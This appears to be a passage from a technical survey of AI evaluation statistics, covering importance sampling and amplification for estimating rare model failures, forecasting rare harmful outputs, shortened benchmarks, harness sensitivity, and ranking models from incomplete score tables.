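Importance sampling reduces the cost by drawing more often where failures are likely and giving each of those failures less weight. Suppose a model answers many versions of one arithmetic question. One version in a hundred contains an awkward number. The model fails on 10% of the awkward versions and never on the others, so its failure rate is 0.1%. An evaluator who runs 1,000 versions at random expects one failure and has a 37% chance of seeing none. With importance sampling, the evaluator would do the following:

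1. Draw awkward versions half the time instead of 1% of the time. About 500 of the 1,000 runs are then awkward, and about 50 of those fail.
2. Count each failure as 1/50, or 0.02, because awkward versions came up 50 times as often as they should have.
3. Add up the weights, which come to 1, and divide by the 1,000 runs. The estimate is 0.1%.

The standard error falls from 0.1 points to 0.014. Random sampling would need about 53,000 runs to match that.

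In symbols, if version z has probability P(z) in ordinary sampling and Q(z) in the new sampling, the estimate from n runs is

(1/n) · Σ f(z_i) · P(z_i) / Q(z_i),

where f is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The estimate is correct on average as long as Q gives some chance to every version on which the model can fail.

However, an estimate that is correct on average can still miss a kind of failure in most runs. Suppose the model also fails on one in 10,000 of the ordinary versions, which raises its true failure rate to 0.11%. The evaluator runs about 500 ordinary versions, and 95% of the time none of them fails, so the estimate stays near 0.10%. In the remaining cases, a single ordinary failure has a weight of 1.98 and adds 0.2 percentage points, which roughly triples the estimate. If failures on ordinary versions were more common among real users' questions, most runs of the test would not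 reveal them.

Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate how often models give harmful answers. They made an unsafe copy of each model by adding a vector to its internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They sampled answers from the copy and weighted each harmful one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. To keep the weights from varying too much, they blended the two models' probabilities or let the unsafe copy write only the start of an answer. Their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

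### The five-nines study

In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) focused on the questions instead and left the models unchanged. "Five nines" means 99.999% accuracy, or ten failures in a million runs. Measuring a failure rate that low with a standard error one-tenth its size takes about ten million random runs.

The researchers turned nine word problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions, into templates with interchangeable names and numbers. Each template had about 100,000 versions. They tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and gpt-oss-20b with low reasoning effort.

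Failures clustered around particular numbers. On a problem about juggling balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures came from versions that contained the fraction 2/7. On a problem about sugar and water, 86% of Qwen's failures came from versions where the water's part of the ratio was 1, which led the model to convert cups into teaspoons needlessly.

The cross-entropy method finds such values automatically. It first samples all values equally, checks which ones appeared in failures, and samples those more often in the next round. Kim and colleagues ran ten rounds, then used the result for importance sampling. They reserved at least 10% of the sampling for uniform draws so that every version could still be selected.

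The largest saving was 156-fold, for Gemini on one template. With 10% uniform draws and the most demanding test of each model, the median saving over the 17 model-template pairs with failures was 4.6-fold, and there was no saving for one pair. The method works best when a few values cause most of the failures.

One template asks what percentage of a fish's length the remoras attached to it add up to. All three models get it right more than 99.9% of the time when they take a majority vote of 16 answers, so an ordinary benchmark would show them as equally good. The estimated failure rates are quite different:

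| Model | Majority of 4 answers | Majority of 8 | Majority of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | not reported | 0.0522% | 0.0254% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.274% | 0.0718% | 0.0328% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.150% | 0.0898% | 0.0614% |

With 16 answers per vote, the 99% confidence intervals extend less than 0.002 points either way and don't overlap, so the differences are unlikely to be due to chance. But the ranking depends on the vote size. Gemini fails almost twice as often as Qwen with four answers and about half as often with 16, presumably because more of its errors are random and a larger vote removes them. The study did not measure how often the models fail when they give a single answer, which is what most users get.

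The ranking also changes from one template to the next. With votes of 16, gpt-oss-20b fails less often than Gemini on versions of a popcorn problem (0.37% against 2.6%) but more often on versions of a dice problem (2.55% against 0.34%). Precise failure rates on one template therefore don't establish which model is more reliable at grade-school maths.

Some model-template pairs produced no failures, so the search had nothing to learn from. For these pairs, Kim and colleagues gave an upper limit of 0.00053% on the failure rate. That limit assumes a million independent trials, but they drew the trials from stored answers to about 100,000 versions, so it is probably too low.

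### Amplify, Locate, Estimate

The five-nines method requires questions with interchangeable parts. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) estimates how often a model fails on a fixed prompt after a developer fine-tunes the model (trains it further) to suppress that failure.

In the main example, the open model Qwen3-8B completes one line of code that compares two secret tokens. It was fine-tuned to use a comparison that always takes the same time. A failure is a plain equality test, whose running time can leak information about the secret. Two thousand answers typically contain no failures.

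ALE first amplifies the failure. As the model writes, ALE compares the probability of each possible next token before and after the fine-tuning, then reverses the change and carries it further:

log p_α(u) = log p_M(u) + α · [log p_M(u) − log p_N(u)] − log Z.

Here u is the next token, M is the original model, N is the fine-tuned one, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting α to −1 gives the fine-tuned model, and setting it to 0 gives the original. Higher values should make the suppressed failure more common.

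Next, ALE finds a value of α at which failures are common but their rate has not begun to level off. It does this by measuring how far the amplified model's probabilities have moved from the original's, which doesn't require judging any answers. In the example, this gave 4.5.

Finally, ALE estimates the original rate. It generates 1,024 answers at the chosen α and judges them all. In the example 124 failed, or 12%. The token probabilities of the failed answers also show how quickly the failure rate changes with α. ALE assumes that the logarithm of the rate follows a straight line with this slope, s, and extends the line back to the model of interest:

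P(β) = P(α*) · e^(s(β − α*)),

where α* is the chosen value and β is −1 for the fine-tuned model.

The result is sensitive to the slope. Over the distance of 5.5 from 4.5 to −1, a slope of 1.5 would reduce 12% to about 0.003%, while a slope of 1.3 would reduce it to about 0.0095%, three times as high.

Despite this, 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of a direct count, for rates as low as a few in 100,000. The budget of 1,024 covers only the judged answers. The search for α used about 1,700 to 2,600 more answers per case on average, but these didn't need to be judged.

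Reichherzer and colleagues also applied importance sampling to the same 1,024 answers. Some results for longer pieces of code show how differently the two estimates can go wrong:

| Direct count | Share of directly counted failures whose code also appeared in the amplified sample | ALE estimate ÷ direct count | Importance sampling ÷ direct count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012% | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 0.010% | 0% | 0.86 | 11 |
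| 0.008% | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 0.39% | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 0.019% | 97% | 1.88 | 1.08 |

When the amplified model failed in different ways from the fine-tuned one, importance sampling was sometimes off by a factor of more than 70. The estimate that was 11 times too high came from one rare failure with a very large weight, as in the arithmetic example. The straight-line estimate was usually more accurate in these cases, although it was once eight times too low. When the two models' failures were mostly the same, importance sampling tended to be more accurate, and the straight-line estimate was once five times too high.

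All 41 targets had at least five directly counted failures, so ALE's accuracy at lower failure rates is unknown. The tests also covered only Qwen3-8B and short pieces of code. ALE needs the full token probabilities of both versions of a model, which outside evaluators usually can't get for closed models. An error of up to threefold is acceptable when two failure rates differ by a factor of a hundred, but it could easily reverse the order of the three models in the five-nines study.

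### Scoring the estimators

An estimate that is ten times too low may be more dangerous than one that is ten times too high. In July 2026, Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, proposed a score for rare-event estimators that takes this into account. For a true rate q and an estimate p, the penalty is

∫ from q to p of (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt.

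The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero, a case some earlier scores could not handle. The exponent α, unrelated to the one in ALE, controls how heavily underestimates are penalized relative to overestimates. If ε is negligible, α = 1.5 penalizes tenfold underestimates and overestimates equally, while α = 2 penalizes the underestimate almost five times as heavily.

Parulekar and Liu tested four estimators on events with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each event was a small model choosing a particular next token on a random input. Earlier researchers had measured the true rates with about four billion runs per type of input. Two of the estimators search for inputs that trigger the event, and they often found none and returned zero. The other two work with the model's internal activations. The new one did better when the scoring penalized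 overestimates and underestimates about equally, leading on two of the three models and nearly tying on the third. The older one did better when the scoring penalized underestimates more, because it tends to overestimate.

The best estimator therefore depends on the purpose of the test. A consistent overestimate would do little harm to a ranking of models if it affected every model equally, but the experiment did not test whether it does. The models had only one, two or four layers, so the results may not carry over to large models.

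### Forecasting from a smaller test

A developer may also want to know how likely the worst prompt is to produce a harmful output once users have sent a model many more prompts than the test contained. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Anthropic, measured each test prompt's probability of producing a particular harmful output and extrapolated from the ten highest probabilities. In this method, the negative logarithm of the highest probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

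Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the output, and the worst of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. The negative logarithm of the chance has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by a third again with each further tenfold increase in prompts, it will reach 4.1 at 100,000 prompts, so the forecast for the worst of them is a chance of about 1.7%. This forecast is possible even if no answer in the small test was harmful.

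Jones and colleagues tested this on two Claude models and their base versions, using generated prompts that asked how to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the prompts, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. In a separate comparison, which used 900 samples to forecast the result for 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten.

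The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the 28% that failed were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. A developer can use the method to detect a serious risk that a small test missed, but it is too imprecise to rank models with similar risks.

### Easy questions, answered correctly every time

Google DeepMind's *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, released on November 24, 2026) tests consistency on easy questions, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. It has 544 prompts in 136 families of four closely related variants. The strictest score counts a family only if the model answers every variant correctly in every run.

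The top five of the 18 models were nearly equal on single tries, answering 96% to 98% of prompts correctly, but their strict scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came first, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Neon. The test included only 136 families, so the top score has a standard error of about 2.3 points as an estimate for similar families.

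Like importance sampling, the exam concentrates on prompts where failures are likely. Its makers kept an initial prompt only if at least one of five existing models had failed it at least once in four tries. But the exam doesn't give failures less weight to correct for this selection, so its scores don't show how often a model fails on easy questions in general. Two of the five models were from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. If new models share the weaknesses of earlier models from the same company, this choice may have given OpenAI's models a small advantage.

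### Failures and uses outside the test

*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) distinguishes testing to discover faults from testing to assess reliability. A test that resembles the intended use may find fewer new faults but still give better evidence of reliability. Importance sampling can serve both purposes, but only for failures that its sampler reaches. The cross-entropy search learns from failures it has already found, and ALE amplifies a failure that somebody has already named. If a model also fails on an unusual phrase that no template or prompt contains, all of these methods could miss that failure and still produce a precise, low estimate of the failure rate.

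Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, with no intent to get around the safeguards, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues assume in their forecasts that prompts in use come from the same distribution as the test prompts, and that nobody adapts their requests to the model's earlier answers.

Zhao therefore argues for assessing reliability for specified users and conditions of use. Even when two models' failure rates are known exactly, the more reliable model can differ between users. Suppose model A fails on 0.01% of everyday requests and 2% of medical ones, while model B fails on 0.05% and 0.5%. If 1% of a user's requests are medical, A is more reliable, with an overall failure rate of 0.03% against 0.05%. If 10% are medical, B is more reliable, with 0.10% against 0.21%.

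## Experiments that rank models on part of a benchmark

If every model takes the same subset of a benchmark's items, no model gets an easier test, but the ranking may still differ from the one on the full benchmark. To measure how much, researchers start with every model's score on every item. They rank the models on a random sample of items, compare that ranking with the full one, and repeat this with many samples. This takes little compute because no model has to run again. Measuring how rankings change when models are missing results on different items requires another kind of experiment.

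### Three measures of agreement

Smock, Sokolov and colleagues built a test of how accurately systems extract tables from scientific articles. In *PubTables-v2* (2025, revised 2026), they drew subsets from the results on 7,680 single pages, with 1,000 subsets at each of seven sizes. In subsets of 63 pages, about 90% of all pairs of systems kept the order they had on the full set, compared with 67% of pairs that were neighbours in the ranking. The complete ranking stayed the same in under 1% of these subsets.

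The 90% is high because the systems in most pairs have very different scores. Scores ran from 0.22 to 0.96 out of 1, and almost any 63 pages are enough to tell the best system from the worst. The 67% is only 17 points better than guessing, which would get 50%.

The results table lists 13 systems, which form 78 pairs, 12 of them neighbours in the ranking. If the experiment included all 13, a typical draw reversed about eight pairs, about four of them neighbours. A draw reproduces the complete ranking only if it keeps all 12 neighbouring pairs in order. If each of these pairs independently stayed in order 67% of the time, this would happen in 0.8% of draws, which fits the reported figure. Each model added to the table therefore makes this measure stricter, even if the test is just as precise.

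Drawing more pages improved the rankings slowly. Neighbouring pairs kept their order about 76% of the time with 500 pages and 90% with 4,000. With 4,000 pages, the complete ranking stayed intact in 33% of draws. Some neighbours were practically tied, such as Claude Opus 4.6 (0.9106) and GPT-5.4 (0.9102). Smock and colleagues conclude that reliable evaluation needs a large test set. That is right if the exact order matters, but 63 pages would be enough to discard the weakest systems.

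### Dropping whole tasks

A suite can also lose whole tasks, which tend to differ from one another more than the items within a task do. *fNIRSAtlas* (Mäkelä and Ruotsalo, 2026) studied this with ten programs that classify recordings of blood oxygen in the brain, for example to tell which hand a person is moving. The design would be the same for language models. For each number of tasks from 2 to 22, the researchers ranked the programs on up to 1,000 combinations of that many tasks.

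With five tasks, the median Spearman correlation with the full ranking was 0.92, and 95% of combinations fell between 0.67 and 0.99. For ten models, a correlation of 0.92 means that a model typically moves about one place from its position in the full ranking, and 0.67 means that it moves more than two. The five tasks shared with an older benchmark gave 0.78, so a set that earlier researchers had used did worse than a typical random set.

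Mäkelä and Ruotsalo also counted how many of the 45 pairs of programs differed significantly. The median was 2 with five tasks and 15 with all 22. Even on the full suite, two thirds of the pairs did not differ significantly, so a subset that reproduces the full ranking almost perfectly is partly reproducing an order that arose by chance.

Choosing the tasks deliberately may help. In *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter*, Gusev and Zaytsev (2026) chose datasets by general features such as their size, without looking at any model's results. Using 5 of 112 time-series datasets, their best method reached a correlation of 0.95. With 30 datasets for recommender systems, however, deliberate selection was hardly better than random choice.

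### When a compact benchmark is enough

Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark*, are more optimistic about small tests. Their benchmark has only 899 multiple-choice items, from 261 subjects. They tested 42 models on it, then drew 1,000 subsets at each of three sizes, keeping the mix of disciplines constant. They call the results preliminary:

| Share of items drawn | Kendall's correlation, top ten models | Pairs reversed, out of 45 | Draws in which the leader stayed first | Error of the subset ÷ error of the full benchmark |
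|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.89 | 2.5 | 94% | 1.0 |
| 70% | 0.93 | 1.6 | 98% | 0.65 |
| 90% | 0.97 | 0.7 | 100% | 0.33 |

These results are compatible with those from PubTables-v2. Whether a pair keeps its order depends mostly on the gap between the two models, divided by the standard error of that gap. Under the normal approximation:

| Gap, in standard errors | Chance that a draw keeps the order |
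|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 1 | 84% |
| 2 | 98% |

On the 899 items, the leader was 3.25 points ahead of the second model, so it usually stayed first. But Jin and colleagues warn that the benchmark cannot distinguish models less than about two points apart, and seven of the nine gaps between neighbours in the top ten are smaller than that. Here too, the order of neighbouring models is uncertain despite the high correlation.

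The last column of the larger table follows from the correction for sampling part of a fixed benchmark. Agreement has to rise as the subset approaches the whole benchmark, so the high agreement in the 90% row is largely guaranteed. A subset of half the items estimates the full score with about as much error as the full benchmark has when it estimates the score on all similar items. The 50% row is therefore the best guide to how far to trust the full ranking. On PubTables-v2, 4,000 of the 7,680 pages is just over half, so by the same reasoning the full ranking has only about a one-in-three chance of being entirely right for similar pages.

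The 50% row also gives reason to doubt the two-point threshold. If a model leads by 3.25 points but loses first place in 6% of draws, the standard error of its lead is about two points. If the draws were without replacement, a lead on new questions of this kind would need to be nearer four points to be significant. The two-point threshold better fits random variation between runs on the same 899 items, since the reported spread was 0.7 points for the leader and 0.3 for the second model.

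### Choosing the items

Random draws waste some effort on items that every model passes or every model fails. Two projects from 2024, tinyBenchmarks and metabench, drew attention to the idea of choosing a few informative items instead. *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (2025) sets out the usual design, which separates source models, whose results on every item are known, from the target models to be tested. The procedure then has three steps:

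1. Use the source models' results to choose the items.
2. Run each target model on those items only.
3. Predict its score on the full benchmark from the pattern found in the source models.

Many methods for the first step use item response theory, which psychologists developed for human tests. In a common version, a model of ability θ passes item i with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−a_i(θ − b_i))),

where b_i is the item's difficulty and a_i its discrimination, meaning how sharply the item separates stronger models from weaker ones. Other methods look for items on which the source models pass and fail alike, and keep one item to represent each group.

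*Random Is Almost Enough?* compared some of these methods with random choice. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, the average errors in the predicted score were, in percentage points:

| Method | 2% of items | 5% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 8.3 | 5.1 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| tinyBenchmarks | 6.2 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Anchor Points | 7.2 | 7.8 | 2.7 | 2.4 |

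Choosing items deliberately instead of at random helped when there were very few items, but made almost no difference once the subset held 20% or more of the benchmark. It also reduced the risk from an unlucky sample. With 2% of the items, the error varied by 3.5 points for random choice but only 1.2 for tinyBenchmarks. Errors in a comparison between models are usually smaller than these, because the models are tested on the same items.

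*Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* partly loses this advantage because its method selects a set of items for each target model. That may improve each estimate, but two target models no longer share all their items.

Even a good set of 50 items does not reliably separate models with similar scores. *Learning More from Less* (2026) reached a rank correlation of 0.71 with 10 items from ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, and 0.92 with 50, but the average error with 50 items was still 3.2 points.

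A selected subset of items can largely preserve the ranking of models while greatly changing their scores. *Benchmark²* (Qian, Huang and colleagues, 2026) kept 35% of the items in 15 benchmarks, favouring items that separate models well and that larger models don't get wrong when smaller ones from the same family get them right. The resulting rankings had an average Kendall correlation of 0.93 with those from the full benchmarks, but Qwen2.5-72B's average score rose from 63.4% to 81.9%, while a weak model's fell from 28.5% to 15.2%. These scores therefore can't be compared with results on the full benchmarks.

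The 0.93 correlation with the full ranking is also somewhat circular, because the filter removes items that contradict the expected order within each family. When Qian and colleagues compared the rankings from repeated draws with one another, the average correlation was only 0.69. Three models not used in the selection moved by an average of one place.

### Models better than the source models

Predictions are less accurate for target models that differ more from the source models. *Anchor Points* (2023) reported that patterns among the source models did not carry over to some targets, and recommended choosing sources from several model families. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, raised the more serious objection that prediction fails for models that are better than all the source models, which are usually the ones people most want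 to test.

Suppose that a benchmark has 1,000 items, and that no source model has ever solved 500 of them. Those items can't distinguish the source models, so the selection ignores them and chooses only from the other 500. Every source model's full score is half its score on the items that some models solve, and the method learns to halve the score. Then two stronger models arrive:

| Model | Items that source models could solve | Items that none could solve | True score | Predicted score |
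|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 95% | 20% | 57.5% | 47.5% |
| D | 90% | 60% | 75.0% | 45.0% |

Both predictions are too low, and they put the models in the wrong order. A random subset would have included some of the unsolved items and probably ranked D first.

### Shorter tests for agents

The savings matter most for agents, which may take many steps on each task. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports a median cost of $163 and a maximum of $1,600 for one run on a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified. The study covered eight agent benchmarks, 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations.

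Ndzomga's rule keeps only tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved. In item response theory, the information a task gives about an agent's ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the agent's probability of passing, so it is highest when p is 50%. The rule cut seven benchmarks from 1,006 tasks to 373, which would save about $447 per agent on the six with cost data.

To test the rule fairly, Ndzomga chose the tasks without using results from the agents being ranked. One test held out single agents, another held out every agent with a particular scaffold, and a third used only agents submitted earlier to choose tasks for later ones. The Spearman correlations with the full ranking were:

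| Benchmark | Tasks before and after | New agent | New scaffold | Later agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 89 → 39 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| GAIA | 165 → 82 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| SWE-bench Verified (50 tasks) | 50 → 21 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| USACO | 307 → 93 | 0.94 | not tested | 0.95 |
| TAU-bench Airline | 50 → 28 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| CoreBench Hard | 45 → 15 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
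| Online Mind2Web | 300 → 95 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.93 |

Predicted scores were less reliable than predicted rankings. Ndzomga measured their accuracy by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than giving every agent the average score. With the best selection method for each benchmark, R² was 0.90 for new agents, 0.71 for later agents and 0.65 for new scaffolds. On Online Mind2Web, R² was negative for new scaffolds, although the rank correlation stayed above 0.90.

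The explanation is that a full score y is roughly a straight-line function of the score x on the selected tasks:

y ≈ αx + β + ε.

A new scaffold may change α and β, which makes predictions from the old values wrong. The predicted order is still correct as long as α is positive and the leftover error ε is smaller than the gaps between agents. Suppose the relation was y = 0.6x + 5 and is now y = 0.6x + 15. For agents that score 40% and 50% on the selected tasks, the old relation predicts full scores of 29% and 35%. Their actual full scores are 39% and 45%, so the predictions are too low but in the right order.

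This argument holds only if the change affects all the compared agents alike. If only the 40% agent uses the new scaffold, its full score is 39% and the other agent's is 35%, so the ranking from the subset is wrong. Ndzomga acknowledges that some developers tune a scaffold to their own models, but suggests that this rarely helps enough to lift a weak model above a much stronger one. That seems plausible for large gaps, but offers little reassurance about small ones. Again using the best method for each benchmark, the lowest Kendall correlation among the tests was 0.80, which means one pair in ten was reversed. The study did not report how often the top agent, or agents ranked next to each other, kept their places.

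On Terminal-Bench, where each agent tries every task five times, random selection did about as well on average as the 30–70% rule. On other benchmarks, its results depended more on which tasks were drawn. On Online Mind2Web, the correlation for random sets of tasks ranged from 0.54 to 0.96, and an evaluator who wants to save money will draw only one set. Averaged over the seven benchmarks, the correlation was 0.94 for the 30–70% rule and 0.88 for random selection. An eighth benchmark, SciCode, had only four suitable tasks out of 65, too few for the rule to work.

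The rule may also work better for average agents than for leading ones. In the simplest version of item response theory, if an average agent passes a task half the time, an agent two units above average would pass it 88% of the time. That task gives less than half the maximum information about the stronger agent. A task that the average agent passes only 12% of the time would give the most information about the stronger agent, but the rule discards it.

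Ndzomga's test of later agents covered only three and a half months, and the selected tasks became less suitable over that period. A large jump in ability could make them obsolete at once, as Zhang, Dorner and Hardt's objection would predict. Ndzomga therefore recommends occasional runs of the full benchmark, and publishing only rankings when using the reduced set. The method also needs about five to ten full runs to start, and closer to 15 for stable results.

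### Items that depend on the harness

Researchers usually check a reduced set under a single harness. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, 2026) tested 12 open models on 3,679 four-option questions under 26 reasonable configurations. The configurations varied in option order, prompt wording, and whether the harness read the model's written answer or picked the option the model gave the highest probability. A question counted as fragile for a model if the choice of configuration could change whether the model got it right.

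An item counted as fragile for a model if at least one result in 26 changed. Items that better separated strong models from weak ones were more likely to be fragile, though the correlation was modest (0.28, with a 95% interval of 0.25 to 0.30). The 100 items that separated models best were fragile for 96% of models on average, compared with 85% for all items. Both figures are so high partly because a single changed result was enough to make an item fragile.

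Parupudi then counted how many models could come first under at least one configuration:

| Items | Models that could come first |
|---|---|
| All 3,679 | 4 |
| 100 at random | 5.1 on average |
| The 100 most discriminating | 5.7 on average |

Most of the increase came from using fewer items. Choosing discriminating items added only about half a model, and that difference is uncertain because Parupudi had to fill 64 of the 100 places from tied items. Between four and seven models could come first, depending on how the ties were broken.

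Even when the models were tested on all the items, the harness configuration affected which one won. Four models won under at least one configuration. Of these, gemma4-31b won 16 configurations, typically by about 180 items, and qwen3-14b won 8, typically by about 100. Labelling the options with digits instead of letters was enough to change which of these two won. The other two models won one configuration each, by only one and three items.

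The experiment covered only multiple-choice questions and models of up to 70 billion parameters, so the effect may differ for agents or the strongest models. If one evaluator runs every model in the same harness, they all take the same test even if some items are fragile, although a different harness might rank another model first. The risk is greater when developers each run a short set in their own harness and readers compare the published scores. Parupudi recommends checking a shortened benchmark under several configurations before relying on it.

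## Experiments that hide known scores to test methods for incomplete tables

A shortened benchmark gives every model the same items. In public score tables, however, developers report scores on different benchmarks, and most cells are empty. Anyone who wants a single ranking from such a table needs a rule for handling the gaps, and ignoring them is often a bad one.

Suppose model A scores 92% on an easy benchmark and 45% on a hard one, while model B was tested only on the easy one and scores 88%. Averaging the available scores puts B first, with 88% to A's 68.5%, even though A did better on the benchmark they share. This is equivalent to assuming that B would also score 88% on the hard benchmark. To tie with A over both, B would need 49% there, four points more than A got.

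Researchers test other rules by hiding some known scores and applying them to the rest. Some then check whether the ranking has changed. Others predict the hidden scores and measure the errors.

### Complete results and partial rankings

Complete-case analysis, the most cautious rule, keeps only the models that have a score on every chosen benchmark. It requires no guesses about missing scores, but it leaves few models to compare, as the complete blocks in BenchPress's table showed. Himmi and colleagues object that discarding data can make an evaluation biased and unreliable. A comparison among the remaining models is still fair for the benchmarks they share, but the winner may not be the best model overall, since a better one may have been excluded for missing a single score.

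Himmi and colleagues keep every system and combine rankings with the Borda count, a voting method. With complete results, a system's total is the sum of its ranks on all tasks, and the lowest total wins. If some systems have no result on a task, they consider every full ranking that agrees with the known order and give each one equal weight. If X beat Y and nobody tested Z, there are three such rankings, with Z first, second or third.

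The average over these rankings has a simple form. When k of n systems have results on a task, the system in place r among them has an expected rank of

r(n + 1) / (k + 1),

and every untested system gets (n + 1)/2, the middle rank. In the example above, A gets 1 on the easy benchmark and 1.5 on the hard one, while B gets 2 and 1.5, so A comes first.

A larger example uses ten systems' scores on XTREME, a multilingual benchmark, with 18 of the 40 scores missing. The last column is the expected rank averaged over the four tasks:

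| System | Classification | Structured prediction | Question answering | Sentence retrieval | Average of available scores | Average expected rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M0 | 90.3 | – | 76.3 | 93.7 | 86.8 | 2.7 |
| M1 | 90.1 | – | 75.0 | – | 82.6 | 5.1 |
| M2 | 89.3 | 75.5 | 75.2 | 92.4 | 83.1 | 5.1 |
| M3 | 89.0 | 76.7 | 73.4 | 93.3 | 83.1 | 4.8 |
| M4 | 88.3 | – | – | – | 88.3 | 5.8 |
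| M5 | – | – | – | – | none | 5.5 |
| M6 | 87.9 | 75.6 | – | 91.9 | 85.1 | 6.7 |
| M7 | – | – | – | 92.6 | 92.6 | 5.3 |
| M8 | – | 75.4 | – | – | 75.4 | 6.0 |
| M9 | 88.2 | 74.6 | – | 89.0 | 83.9 | 8.1 |

Averaging puts M7 first because its only score is on the task with the highest scores, even though M0 and M3 both beat it on that task. The Borda count puts M0 first, and M0 did have the best score on all three tasks it took. Complete-case analysis leaves only M2 and M3, which tie at 83.1. If the evaluator drops structured prediction, M0 also qualifies and wins, so which systems can be compared depends on the choice of tasks.

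The Borda ranking places M5 sixth, ahead of four systems that have scores, even though M5 has none. The method gives a system the middle rank on any task it did not take, so a missing score counts for more than a result in the lower half. M8 also finishes above M6, although M6 beat it on the only task they both took.

To test the Borda ranking, Himmi and colleagues randomly deleted growing shares of the scores from four collections of results, the largest with 105 systems. They then compared each method's ranking with the one it produced from the full data. When 5% to 40% of the scores were missing, the Kendall correlation between the two rankings was often more than 0.1 higher for Borda than for plain averaging.

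This test measures only stability, so even a rule that listed systems alphabetically would get a perfect score. The two methods ranked the same system first only 10% of the time on the GLUE collection of language tasks, and 52% of the time on the GEM collection. The Borda count has a clear advantage on GEM, which mixes quantities that have no common scale, such as text quality and vocabulary size. But when all the benchmarks report percentages, it discards useful information, because it treats a lead of 0.1 points the same as a lead of 20.

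Himmi and colleagues also give a margin of error for the share of comparisons that one system wins against another:

√(−ln δ / 2z),

where z is the number of comparisons and δ is the accepted chance of error. With δ at 5%, the margin falls below one half only from six comparisons on. On four tasks, therefore, even a system that beat another every time would not be significantly better by this standard.

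### One curve per benchmark

Linking puts scores from different benchmarks on one scale by using the models they have in common. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, do this with the equation

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

C_m is the capability of model m and D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b. When they are equal, the model scores 50%. The slope α_b measures how fast scores on the benchmark rise with capability. This is the curve that item response theory uses for single questions, applied to whole benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method on continually updated data and rescales the results to make them easier to read.

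A computer adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the known ones. Adding the same constant to every capability and difficulty would not change the predictions, so the scale needs a fixed point. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common sense, to 0 and its slope to 1.

For models A and B, suppose the easy benchmark has difficulty 0 and both benchmarks have slope 1. A's 92% on the easy benchmark then implies a capability of 2.44, and its 45% on the hard benchmark implies a difficulty of 2.64 for that benchmark. B's 88% on the easy benchmark implies a capability of 1.99, which gives a predicted score of 34% on the hard one. B's average would be 61%, compared with 68.5% for A.

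If the hard benchmark's slope were 2, the prediction for B would be 25%. Scores from two models aren't enough to determine the slope, so the method needs many models with overlapping results. Ho and colleagues left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, and got more implausible capability estimates when they relaxed this rule. Their final table had 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores, so about a fifth of its cells were filled.

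The estimates are also more sensitive to small score changes near the ends of the curve. Raising B's score on the easy benchmark from 88% to 95% would raise its estimated capability by 0.95, but raising it from 50% to 57% would add only 0.28. If a model has scores only on nearly solved benchmarks, its capability estimate is therefore imprecise, even if those scores are accurate to within a few points.

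In a test that hid a tenth of the scores at a time, the typical error (root mean square) was about 10 points. Replacing the S-shaped curve with a straight line cut off at 0 and 100% gave almost the same accuracy.

The assumption that one number describes a model matters more. On SWE-bench Verified, the predictions were too low for models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and too high for models such as Gemini 2.0 Flash. On GeoBench, which tests whether models can tell where a picture was taken, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. If a developer published only coding scores for a model that was especially good at coding, the method would overestimate the model's scores on everything else, even if the developer did not mean to mislead.

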